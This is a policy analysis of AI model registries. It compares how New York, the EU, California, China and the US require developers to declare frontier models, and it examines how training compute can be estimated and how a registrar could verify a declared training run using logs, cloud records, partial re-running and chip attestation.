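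It is hard to predict how often the AI Office will do this. The Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss concerns informally with a provider. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies across the world. The Office can also draw on complaints from businesses that build products on a general-purpose model, and on a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Officials might learn more about a training run's compute from a complaint by an engineer who had worked on it than from the developer's paperwork.

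Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone will not be enough, because the Office enforces rules whose key terms still depend partly on providers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive, and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Her objection is strong for safety claims, since an official who certified that a developer had tested a model properly might be certifying only that the developer had met its own standard. It is weaker for compute figures, because the law sets the threshold and the Commission has published a method.

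The EU records developers' entries and can investigate them. This is more demanding than New York's scheme, because a developer that lies to the EU runs the risk that an official will ask for its files. But someone relying on an entry could not treat it as certified, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish whether officials have checked it, what test they used, or what they found.

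### California requires publication, not registration

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law but creates no register of developers, models or runs. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks on their own websites. Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require the report to state training compute.

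In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports create a public entry for each model.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If X published a false compute figure for Y, it is doubtful that this would count as a statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, and Illinois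 will add independent audits from 2027.

A legislature can therefore punish false declarations without keeping a register. But California has no official list where people can look up which developers the law covers. They must guess at the names and visit each developer's website, and with no list to check against, they can miss a developer that publishes nothing.

### What a Chinese filing number means

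China has been numbering AI systems longer than any other country. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people must file within ten working days of launch. They submit their name, the type of algorithm, its field of use, their own assessment report on the algorithm, and a description for publication.

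If the papers are complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, must enter the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish it. The rules do not require officials to confirm that the description is accurate. The provider then has to display the number on its website or app. If the regulator later finds that a provider obtained its number with false papers, it can cancel the filing. In serious cases it can also fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or very roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

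The regulator gave its plainest explanation of a filing number under a similar scheme for blockchain services. When it published the first list of services in March 2019, it stated that filing only registered information about a service and did not amount to approval of the company or its products. It also barred anyone from using the filing for commercial purposes. The algorithm rules contain no such disclaimer, but the regulator issues a number under them when the paperwork is complete, so the number can hardly mean more than registration. A similar disclaimer would suit the certificate and logo that McKernon and colleagues propose.

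Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion to complete a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published instructions for this assessment. In one test, the provider draws at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, and reviewers must find at least 96% of them acceptable. The provider submits the results with its application. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also tested the models with their own questions, mainly to see how they handled politically sensitive subjects.

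This does more than collect documents, because an official who questions a model gets evidence that did not come from its provider and can refuse the filing if the answers are unacceptable. A filing number for a generative AI service is therefore somewhat like a certified entry, although the public list gives only basic details, such as the names of the service and the company, and leaves out the test results. The tests cover content, so a model could pass all of them even if its developer had misstated the training compute, which the list does not show.

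China also requires customers that build a public product on a filed model to display the model's name and filing number. This resembles Hadfield's proposal that commercial customers should check a model's registration, but the public learns only that the underlying model has been through the filing procedure.

### The US reporting duty that President Trump revoked

Of these governments, the United States has come closest to a register of training runs, though its version was confidential. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order instructed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence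 data.

The order required these companies to report their current and planned training, who owned the resulting weights and who possessed them, how the companies protected the weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. It treated owning the weights and possessing them as separate facts. New York's disclosure statement doesn't cover training runs or who possesses the weights.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. An official with both reports could have asked whether X's declared machines could perform its declared run, and whether they had spare time for an undeclared one. The order did not require anyone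 to make that comparison, and did not provide for a public list.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. No federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

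The table sets out what each law requires and what a reader could safely conclude from its public list.

| Law | Who declares | Checks on the content | Who makes them | What the public list shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million, about their identity, offices and owners | None required | DIGIT may penalise false information; the Binghamton centre helps review safety frameworks, not statements | The developer has filed a statement |
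| EU, Article 52 | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Any argument that the model poses no systemic risk; documents and the model itself if the AI Office investigates | European Commission, through its AI Office | The model has the legal status of posing systemic risk (unclear whether the list is public yet) |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly on their own websites | None required before publication | Attorney General, who may sue over some false statements | No list |
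| China, algorithm filing | Providers of services that can influence public opinion | Whether the papers are complete | Cyberspace Administration of China | The provider filed complete papers and received a number |
| China, generative AI filing | Providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Security assessment of training data and outputs | The provider, then officials | The service completed the procedure |
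| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and holders of large computing clusters | None required | Nobody specified | No list |

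## How precisely can the compute of a training run be stated?

Developers estimate training compute, and two careful people working from the same records can arrive at different figures. Before a certifier can check a figure, someone has to decide how to estimate compute and what to count. The most detailed rules so far are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. New York's law sets a compute threshold without giving a method or a margin of error.

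### Counting from the chips

An annex to the guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based one uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, and H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%.

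Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100. At that speed, the chips would perform about 2.56 × 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 40% utilisation the total is 1.03 × 10^26, just above the threshold in California and New York, while at 35% it is 9.0 × 10^25, just below. The run reaches the threshold at about 39%. Someone who knew the exact number of chips and days, but only the typical range for utilisation, could place the total anywhere from 5.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

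Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. A chip works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A certifier who applied the 16-bit peak to an 8-bit run would therefore calculate about half the correct total. Some runs mix formats, and when nobody can separate the work done in each, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which overstates the total.

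### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method starts from the model's size and its training data. It is simplest for a dense transformer. The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters on every token. For these models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. A model with 600 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens would need about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as X's run at 40% utilisation.

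Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. If only a tenth were active, using the full count would overstate compute tenfold. D has to count tokens each time they are repeated. One model in the annex was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

When a developer provides all the details, the short formula works well. Erben and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation that included the extra computation for long texts gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also cite earlier work in which the hardware and architecture methods never differed by more than a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

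However, agreement between the two methods does not always confirm the compute figure, because engineers often calculate utilisation from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes per second. If a certifier puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result is 6 × P × D again. An independent check needs a utilisation figure measured on the chips. That figure will include some work that the Commission lets developers leave out, such as results that the chips recalculate to save memory.

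### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". Providers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this leeway partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training has finished.

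Suppose New York adopted the same margin and X declared 9.6 × 10^25. Thirty per cent of that is 2.9 × 10^25, so the true figure could be between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. X's run could be 25% over the threshold even though X had filed an acceptable figure below it. A declaration between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 would not establish whether the run exceeded the threshold. The same is true of declarations between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 at the EU's lower threshold.

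The 10% margin proposed by McKernon and colleagues would narrow the range around 9.6 × 10^25 to between 8.6 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26, which still includes the 10^26 threshold. The margin would have to be about 4% to put the run clearly below it. For Llama 3.1, the choice between a short and a long version of the same formula changed the result by more than that 4%. Rounding can also hide whether a run exceeded the threshold, because the guidelines ask for two significant figures in a notice, and 1.03 × 10^26 then becomes 1.0 × 10^26.

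The words "best judgement" also make certification harder. They suit a rule about whether a developer acted honestly, since a developer should not be fined for a reasonable mistake. But someone relying on a certificate wants to know whether the figure is right, so the certificate would need an error margin for the figure itself.

### What has to be added up

A certifier could know exactly what every chip did and still not know the training compute, because someone has to decide which work counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. The EU's AI Act counts compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and the Commission's guidelines provide much of the detail.

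*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count that would leave fewer loopholes. The table compares this proposal with the guidelines and with the definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Work | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
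| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | Count | Not specified |
| Training a larger model whose outputs train this one | Leave out | Count, unless the larger model was already openly available | Not specified |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Leave out experiments that only taught the engineers something | Count discarded branches | Not specified |
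| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if it doesn't improve capabilities | Not specified |

Reinforcement learning shows how much these choices can matter. The model writes many attempted answers, software scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the better ones. Suppose X's 600-billion-parameter model finished its main run at 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It then writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and X trains it on the best 2 trillion. Writing the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the training adds 7.2 × 10^24. If every attempt counts, as the Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to require, the total rises to 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds the threshold.

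An older paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describes fine-tuning compute as small compared with that of the main training run, and as impractical to keep measuring. It is hard to tell how far this still holds for models trained to reason at length. Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, among the companies building these models, had published details of how it divided its compute.

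Discarded work raises a similar problem. The guidelines exclude exploratory research but don't specify whether to count a stretch of the main run that a developer discards and repeats after a fault. At 40% utilisation, X's run adds about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so leaving out one discarded week would lower its total from 1.03 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^25.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more powerful one, leaves a larger gap. In an example from Casper and colleagues, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 was partly distilled. They also credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting such "teacher" models, but the final version leaves them out. A developer can therefore declare little compute for a model that got much of its ability from a far larger run.

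Experts advising the Commission disagreed with its rule for counting the compute of merged models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all ten, 10^26 FLOP.

Developers also do a great deal of computing beyond these items. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. It would be unreasonable to count all of that toward one model, but a developer that wanted to report a lower figure could move work into any of these categories.

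Chip records alone won't expose this, because they show how heavily the chips were used but not for what purpose. For that reason, Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques from the count. The Commission excluded several anyway, so a certifier who follows its guidelines will need the kind of report that Casper and colleagues recommend. It would list each activity's purpose and compute, show how the compute was calculated, and give the reason for anything left out.

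### When a changed model becomes a new entry

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the long initial run that gives it general abilities. Any later changes by the same developer, even after release, count as part of the same model. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spent another 5 × 10^25 on it after release, it would still be one model, with a total of 2.5 × 10^26. A registry that followed this rule would update the existing entry, so each figure would need a date. McKernon and colleagues would require a new entry, because the 25% increase exceeds their limit of about 20%.

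Under the guidelines, another company, W, that modifies Y normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of Y's training compute, or 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in this case. If W doesn't know Y's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. W would then take on a provider's duties at one-twentieth of the compute, only because X had kept its figure secret. A published entry would remove that problem, although a 30% margin on Y's total would still leave W's limit between 4.7 × 10^25 and 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large at present.

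New York, like California, counts the compute from the original training run plus any the developer uses for later training and other material modifications. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators took this definition almost word for word from California and dropped an earlier provision on distillation.

New York has no one-third rule. On the most natural reading of the Act, W becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. If W used 9 × 10^25 operations to modify Y, it would probably be the provider of a new model in the EU but not a frontier developer in New York. Large developers also set their own criteria for when they have modified a model enough to require a new transparency report.

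### How well can outsiders estimate compute?

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the institute fills in the compute figures in its public database. If a developer has published a figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise its researchers apply one of the two formulas, assuming utilisation of 30–50% for large runs if they have no better figure. When they know very little about a model, they can estimate its compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

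Epoch AI gives each of its figures one of three confidence labels. Each label corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows these ranges for an estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | Typical basis | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer published the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it | 6.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Further details are missing, such as the number format | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 |
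| Speculative | Researchers also have to guess the hardware or training time | 6.5 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^27 |

These are broad categories, and a figure a developer has published in full is probably accurate to well within a factor of three. But even the narrowest range includes the American threshold, and the widest extends below the EU's. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and run length. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately, so its main figure may not match a legal total.

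A compute figure estimated from a model's test scores also gives a regulator no new information about what the model can do. Epoch AI itself advises researchers to exclude such figures from studies of how compute relates to test scores.

For recent closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, there is often no outside estimate of training compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected AI systems. It found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. If a developer declared a figure for a new closed model, outsiders would usually have nothing to compare it with. The number of models a registry should expect is also uncertain. Epoch AI's more extreme scenarios for notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 range from about 10 to 80.

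### What could a certificate state?

A certificate for model Y could read: "Between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP up to 1 March 2026, estimated from hardware records and counted under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025." Giving "2 × 10^26" alone would imply more precision than either method can provide. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods give only approximations, because the software that controls the chips also affects how many operations they perform.

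Many relying parties would need less than this. A customer who wants to know which law applies to Y only needs to know that its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, and a certifier could safely state that because the whole range lies above the threshold. It can also be easy to establish that a run falls below the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a customer's total use of a computing cluster sets an upper limit on any single run there. If that total is under 10^26 FLOP, so is each of the customer's runs on the cluster, although the developer may have done part of the training elsewhere.

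An accurate certificate for the run that X declared at 9.6 × 10^25 would have to leave open whether the run crossed the threshold. This uncertainty matters more for the law than for safety, since a model just above the threshold is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one just below it. Legislators could treat a run as above the threshold whenever the top of its certified range is. X would then have a reason to keep better records, because they might narrow the range enough to put all of it below the threshold.

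## How can a registrar check that a declared run took place as described?

A margin of error is only useful if the registrar has something to compare the declaration with. Suppose company X declares that it trained model Y with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, using 50,000 chips for about 116 days. The registrar could check this against X's own files, the records of the company that rents X its chips, a repeat of some of the training, or the chips themselves. X could falsify some of this evidence much more easily than the rest, but the evidence that is hardest to falsify tends either to expose X's trade secrets or to need technology that nobody has yet shown working on a frontier run.

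### The developer's own statement and files

The weakest evidence is a signed statement in which a named officer with authority to speak for X vouches for the figure. Any registrar could ask for one today, and X would not have to disclose anything beyond the declaration. But X is still vouching for itself, and in a large company the officer probably has no first-hand knowledge of the figure.

X's internal logs are better evidence. The software that manages a large training run records when the chips were working, how many tokens the model has processed and how its error rate has fallen. Developers also routinely save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training. An inspector can compare these files with each other and with the declared dates and compute, so a developer that invented a run would have to make them all consistent. *Verifying International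 Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a further test that an invented run would have to pass: the performance of successive checkpoints should follow scaling laws, the regular curves along which models improve as developers spend more compute.

However, X controls the logs and could rewrite them to agree. A registrar can make this harder by collecting hashes during training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If X files a hash of its logs and latest checkpoint every week, the registrar learns nothing about their contents, but X cannot swap the files later without being caught. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that responsible companies could start publishing hashes of their training records now. A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that its contents are true. To judge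 the contents, an inspector has to open the logs, which show the model's size, the amount of data and the training schedule.

### What a cloud provider's records can confirm

If X rents its chips, the cloud provider holds records that X did not write. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares these records by how easily a customer could distort them. Billing records show what hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, and are very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Providers also record power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is working. A customer could distort these measurements by changing how its software runs, but doing so would probably slow its training. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

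At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 chips could perform almost 5 × 10^26 operations in 116 days. The bill therefore shows that X had enough computing power for the declared run, but it is equally consistent with a true figure of 3 × 10^26. If the provider also measured average utilisation at 40%, the estimate would fall to about 2 × 10^26, which would independently support X's figure.

The provider would still need to know whether the chips were training a model, since they could have been used to answer customers' questions or run a climate simulation. Large training runs leave a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in characteristic ways, and send little to the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a study in which software trained on records from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model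 designs with 95% accuracy. Most of the research used jobs that the researchers had run themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so identifying training in a commercial data centre would probably be harder. The paper also warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. The error rate matters less for a declared run, because X has already disclosed the job and the provider only has to confirm that it looks like training.

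A registrar could use this evidence today, and it exposes fairly little. The bill shows how many chips X used and for how long, and the utilisation figure shows how efficiently X's engineers used them, but the provider already has much of this information. The main weakness is that the provider may not be independent of X, since some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. If X owns the data centre, the provider's records are X's own internal logs. An electricity supplier's meter readings would still come from outside X, but they would show only that the site was busy.

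### Re-running part of the training

A cloud provider's records can show that somebody trained something, but not that the training produced the declared model. To check this, a registrar could repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the declared model's. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run and might still be inconclusive. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid weights. Even with identical starting weights, small differences in how chips round their results make two runs diverge.

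Shavit proposes re-running only short stretches, each beginning from a checkpoint that X saved. He adapts a 2021 method called proof of learning, which was designed to settle who owns a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add further safeguards. Put together, the procedure would work like this:

1. Before training, X fixes its settings and data and files hashes of them. A public formula turns the hash of the data into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data, so X has almost no control over either.
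2. During training, X saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment.
3. After training, X files hashes of all the checkpoints.
4. The registrar then picks some segments at random.
5. X loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
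6. For each chosen segment, the cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
7. The cluster reports whether each segment passed. The registrar never sees the data or the weights.

Because of the rounding differences, the registrar has to allow some tolerance in step 6. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the re-run result and the saved checkpoint by the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units in the original run and 10.2 in the re-run, and ended 0.3 units apart, the error is about 3%. Loosening the tolerance fails fewer honest developers but lets more small falsifications pass.

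If a segment passes, the declared data and settings do lead from one checkpoint to the next. The registrar also needs to know that X hasn't prepared a second, false history that ends at the same weights. For example, X could keep every declared run below the threshold by presenting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from the weights where the last one stopped. Step 1 is meant to prevent this, because already trained weights would not match the public formula. Fixing the data in advance also stops X from designing data to steer the model towards weights X already has.

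Nobody has proved that these safeguards are enough. Researchers found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method, and checking a registry entry is harder because the developer knows how the model was really trained and might be willing to spend more on a false history than the real run cost. But Shavit points out that the developer has to commit to its account without knowing which tests the registrar will use. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

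### How many segments should the registrar check?

Suppose that a share f of the segments is false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of hitting at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of segments are false, 60 draws will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. The table shows how quickly this probability changes for a run with 2,000 segments.

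| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 draws hit one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | About 300 |
| 0.05% (a single segment) | 3% | Nearly all of them |

A larger run takes more computing to check, even though the number of draws stays the same. Sixty segments out of 2,000 are 3% of the training. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, working as efficiently as X's 50,000, would need about 174 days to re-run them. If X divided the run into 20,000 segments, the same 60 draws would take about 17 days, but X would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the registrar's computing. X could re-run a chosen segment on its own chips and save more closely spaced checkpoints, and the registrar could then check a few of the shorter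 pieces between them.

Random sampling catches some ways of understating compute much better than others. Suppose X declares 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP but used 1.2 × 10^26, a quarter more. If it spread the extra training evenly, every segment would be misreported and a single draw might expose it. If it packed the extra training into 5% of the segments, each of those would contain six times the declared work, and the weights would probably move suspiciously far.

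But X could also hide a huge amount of training behind one false segment, by training a model in secret and joining the end of that run to the honest beginning of another. A check of sixty random segments would catch the join only 3% of the time, so the registrar would also need to measure how far the weights moved in every segment and re-run any that stand out.

The formula also assumes that the registrar chooses segments at random after X has committed to its files, and that a false segment always fails when re-run. If half of the false segments passed because the tolerance was too loose, the 95% chance in the example would fall to 78%. X also has to trust the cluster with its weights, data and code, and a leak could do far more damage than a false entry.

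### What experiments have shown

Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 30 million times less than Y. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

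A registrar can use less compute than re-running the training would take by testing what the model has memorised. A model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. This advantage is greatest at the checkpoint saved straight after training on that text, then fades. The registrar can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows the advantage on the data that the developer says came just before it. Testing 1% of the data in every segment between checkpoints, together with the checks on starting weights and data order, would take about 1.3% of the original training compute. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

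The researchers then tried to cheat their own tests:

- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it did not remember the data from before it.
- **Inventing checkpoints to smooth over a jump.** The invented checkpoints failed the memory test.
- **Skipping some of the declared data.** The memory test distinguished honest segments from ones that had skipped as little as 5%.
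- **Training on extra, undeclared data.** The memory test missed this completely, because the registrar doesn't have the extra text to test. Re-running the segment caught it, even when the addition was only 5% and came from a different source.

A developer that wanted to understate its compute would be most likely to add undeclared data, so the low-compute test can't replace re-running. The researchers acknowledge that the two tests together would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the weights.

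The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because X can't commit in advance to data that the model hasn't generated yet. If reinforcement learning took a run over the threshold, as in the earlier example, a registrar could confirm the whole main run but not check the reinforcement learning.

A larger demonstration followed in September 2026, when Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues described in *OPEN-1B* a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that their company, Gensyn, trained on 400 billion tokens. They removed the need for a tolerance by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. Anyone can replay a training step on a single consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and should get the same result down to the last bit, so even a tiny amount of undeclared data in that step would show up.

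Exact replay is slow. On Gensyn's 48 H100 chips, its software was about five times slower than a standard optimised version, and nearly seven times slower when it also hashed the model's state at every step, as it did in the Open-1B run. At a fifth of the speed, Y's 116-day run would take about 580 days on its original chips. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training for tampering, also concludes that exact replay is difficult to use in optimised training. Open-1B took roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of Y's compute. The account of that run comes from Gensyn itself.

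Gensyn also published all the data, code and checkpoints. A company with trade secrets would refuse to do that, though it might agree to a replay inside a trusted cluster. Donaghy and colleagues claim that the final hash proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but that would be true only if auditors together replayed every step. If they replay only a sample, the sampling formula still applies.

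No form of re-running can by itself establish the total compute that counts under the law. Re-running covers only the steps from the starting weights to the finished model, but the European Commission's guidelines also count work done alongside them, such as generating private synthetic data. The registrar would still need logs or measurements from the chips to check that work.

### Signed records from chips and training platforms

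Chips could produce their own evidence as they work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with a built-in meter that measures its activity, for example by counting clock cycles. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, would collect the readings. The chip would then sign them with a secret key that never leaves it, producing a record called an attestation. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the readings came from that chip.

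The registrar could estimate the compute from meter readings from all 50,000 chips, without seeing X's code, data or weights. The meters would also measure work that re-running misses, including reinforcement learning. But they would not show which model the work produced unless the chips also recorded something about the weights.

If X owns the chips, it has physical control of them and could try to steal their keys, tamper with their meters or leave some chips out of its report. O'Gara and colleagues list attestation across many chips and machines as an open research problem. They note that Nvidia's H100 has the encryption hardware to protect a job on a single chip, but that a job spread over many chips would probably require encrypting the links between them too.

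Shavit expects that an owner with enough money and time could defeat a chip's protections, so he would have inspectors check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. In his design, each chip also saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. X would later have to produce a training history that accounts for each hash. This would connect the checkpoints that the registrar re-runs to the chips that did the original work.

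The registrar could also trust the platform that runs the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that trains a model on a developer's behalf and writes the record itself. The developer uploads a model, data and settings. The platform runs an approved training program, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them, called an AI bill of materials. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, which makes it much harder for them to interfere with the record.

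In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds for training jobs that lasted between 13 seconds and nearly four minutes. But the system ran on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, and could only train models for simple classification and prediction tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that isn't ready for real use. Anyone who stole the platform's signing key could forge its records, and the platform can't detect whether the data it hashes is harmful or biased.

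The ban on custom code would seriously hinder frontier developers, which write much of their own training software. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually let developers run their own code without being able to alter the record. They also describe existing systems that use such hardware, including AICert, which so far supports only fine-tuning within a fixed software package.

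In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that X performed the declared calculations, and nobody would need to trust the chips or the platform. *OVIG* reports that such proofs still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

### How soon could a registrar use these methods?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of such methods need years of research and development before they can be used. They consider partial re-running difficult because it needs a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Identifying training from outside measurements such as power use would also be difficult if the developer tried to disguise it.

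Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing AI chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could compare the chip's memory contents with the work its owner had declared. They estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years if someone took on the work. In June 2026 *OVIG* still described hardware attestation as an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

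These estimates are for a government with a great deal of money and skill, such as the United States or China, trying to evade a treaty. A national registrar dealing with a company has an easier job if the law lets it enter data centres, question engineers and punish false answers. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. An inspector who can watch X's engineers measure the chips' utilisation doesn't need a tamper-proof meter in every chip, although the engineers could still mislead one who didn't understand the system.

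### What could the registrar write in the entry?

The wording of an entry should claim no more than the evidence supports. The table gives possible wording for Y at each level.

| Evidence | What the registrar could write | What it would be certifying |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's signed statement | "X declared on 1 March 2026 that it trained Y with 2 × 10^26 FLOP." | Nothing; the entry is only recorded |
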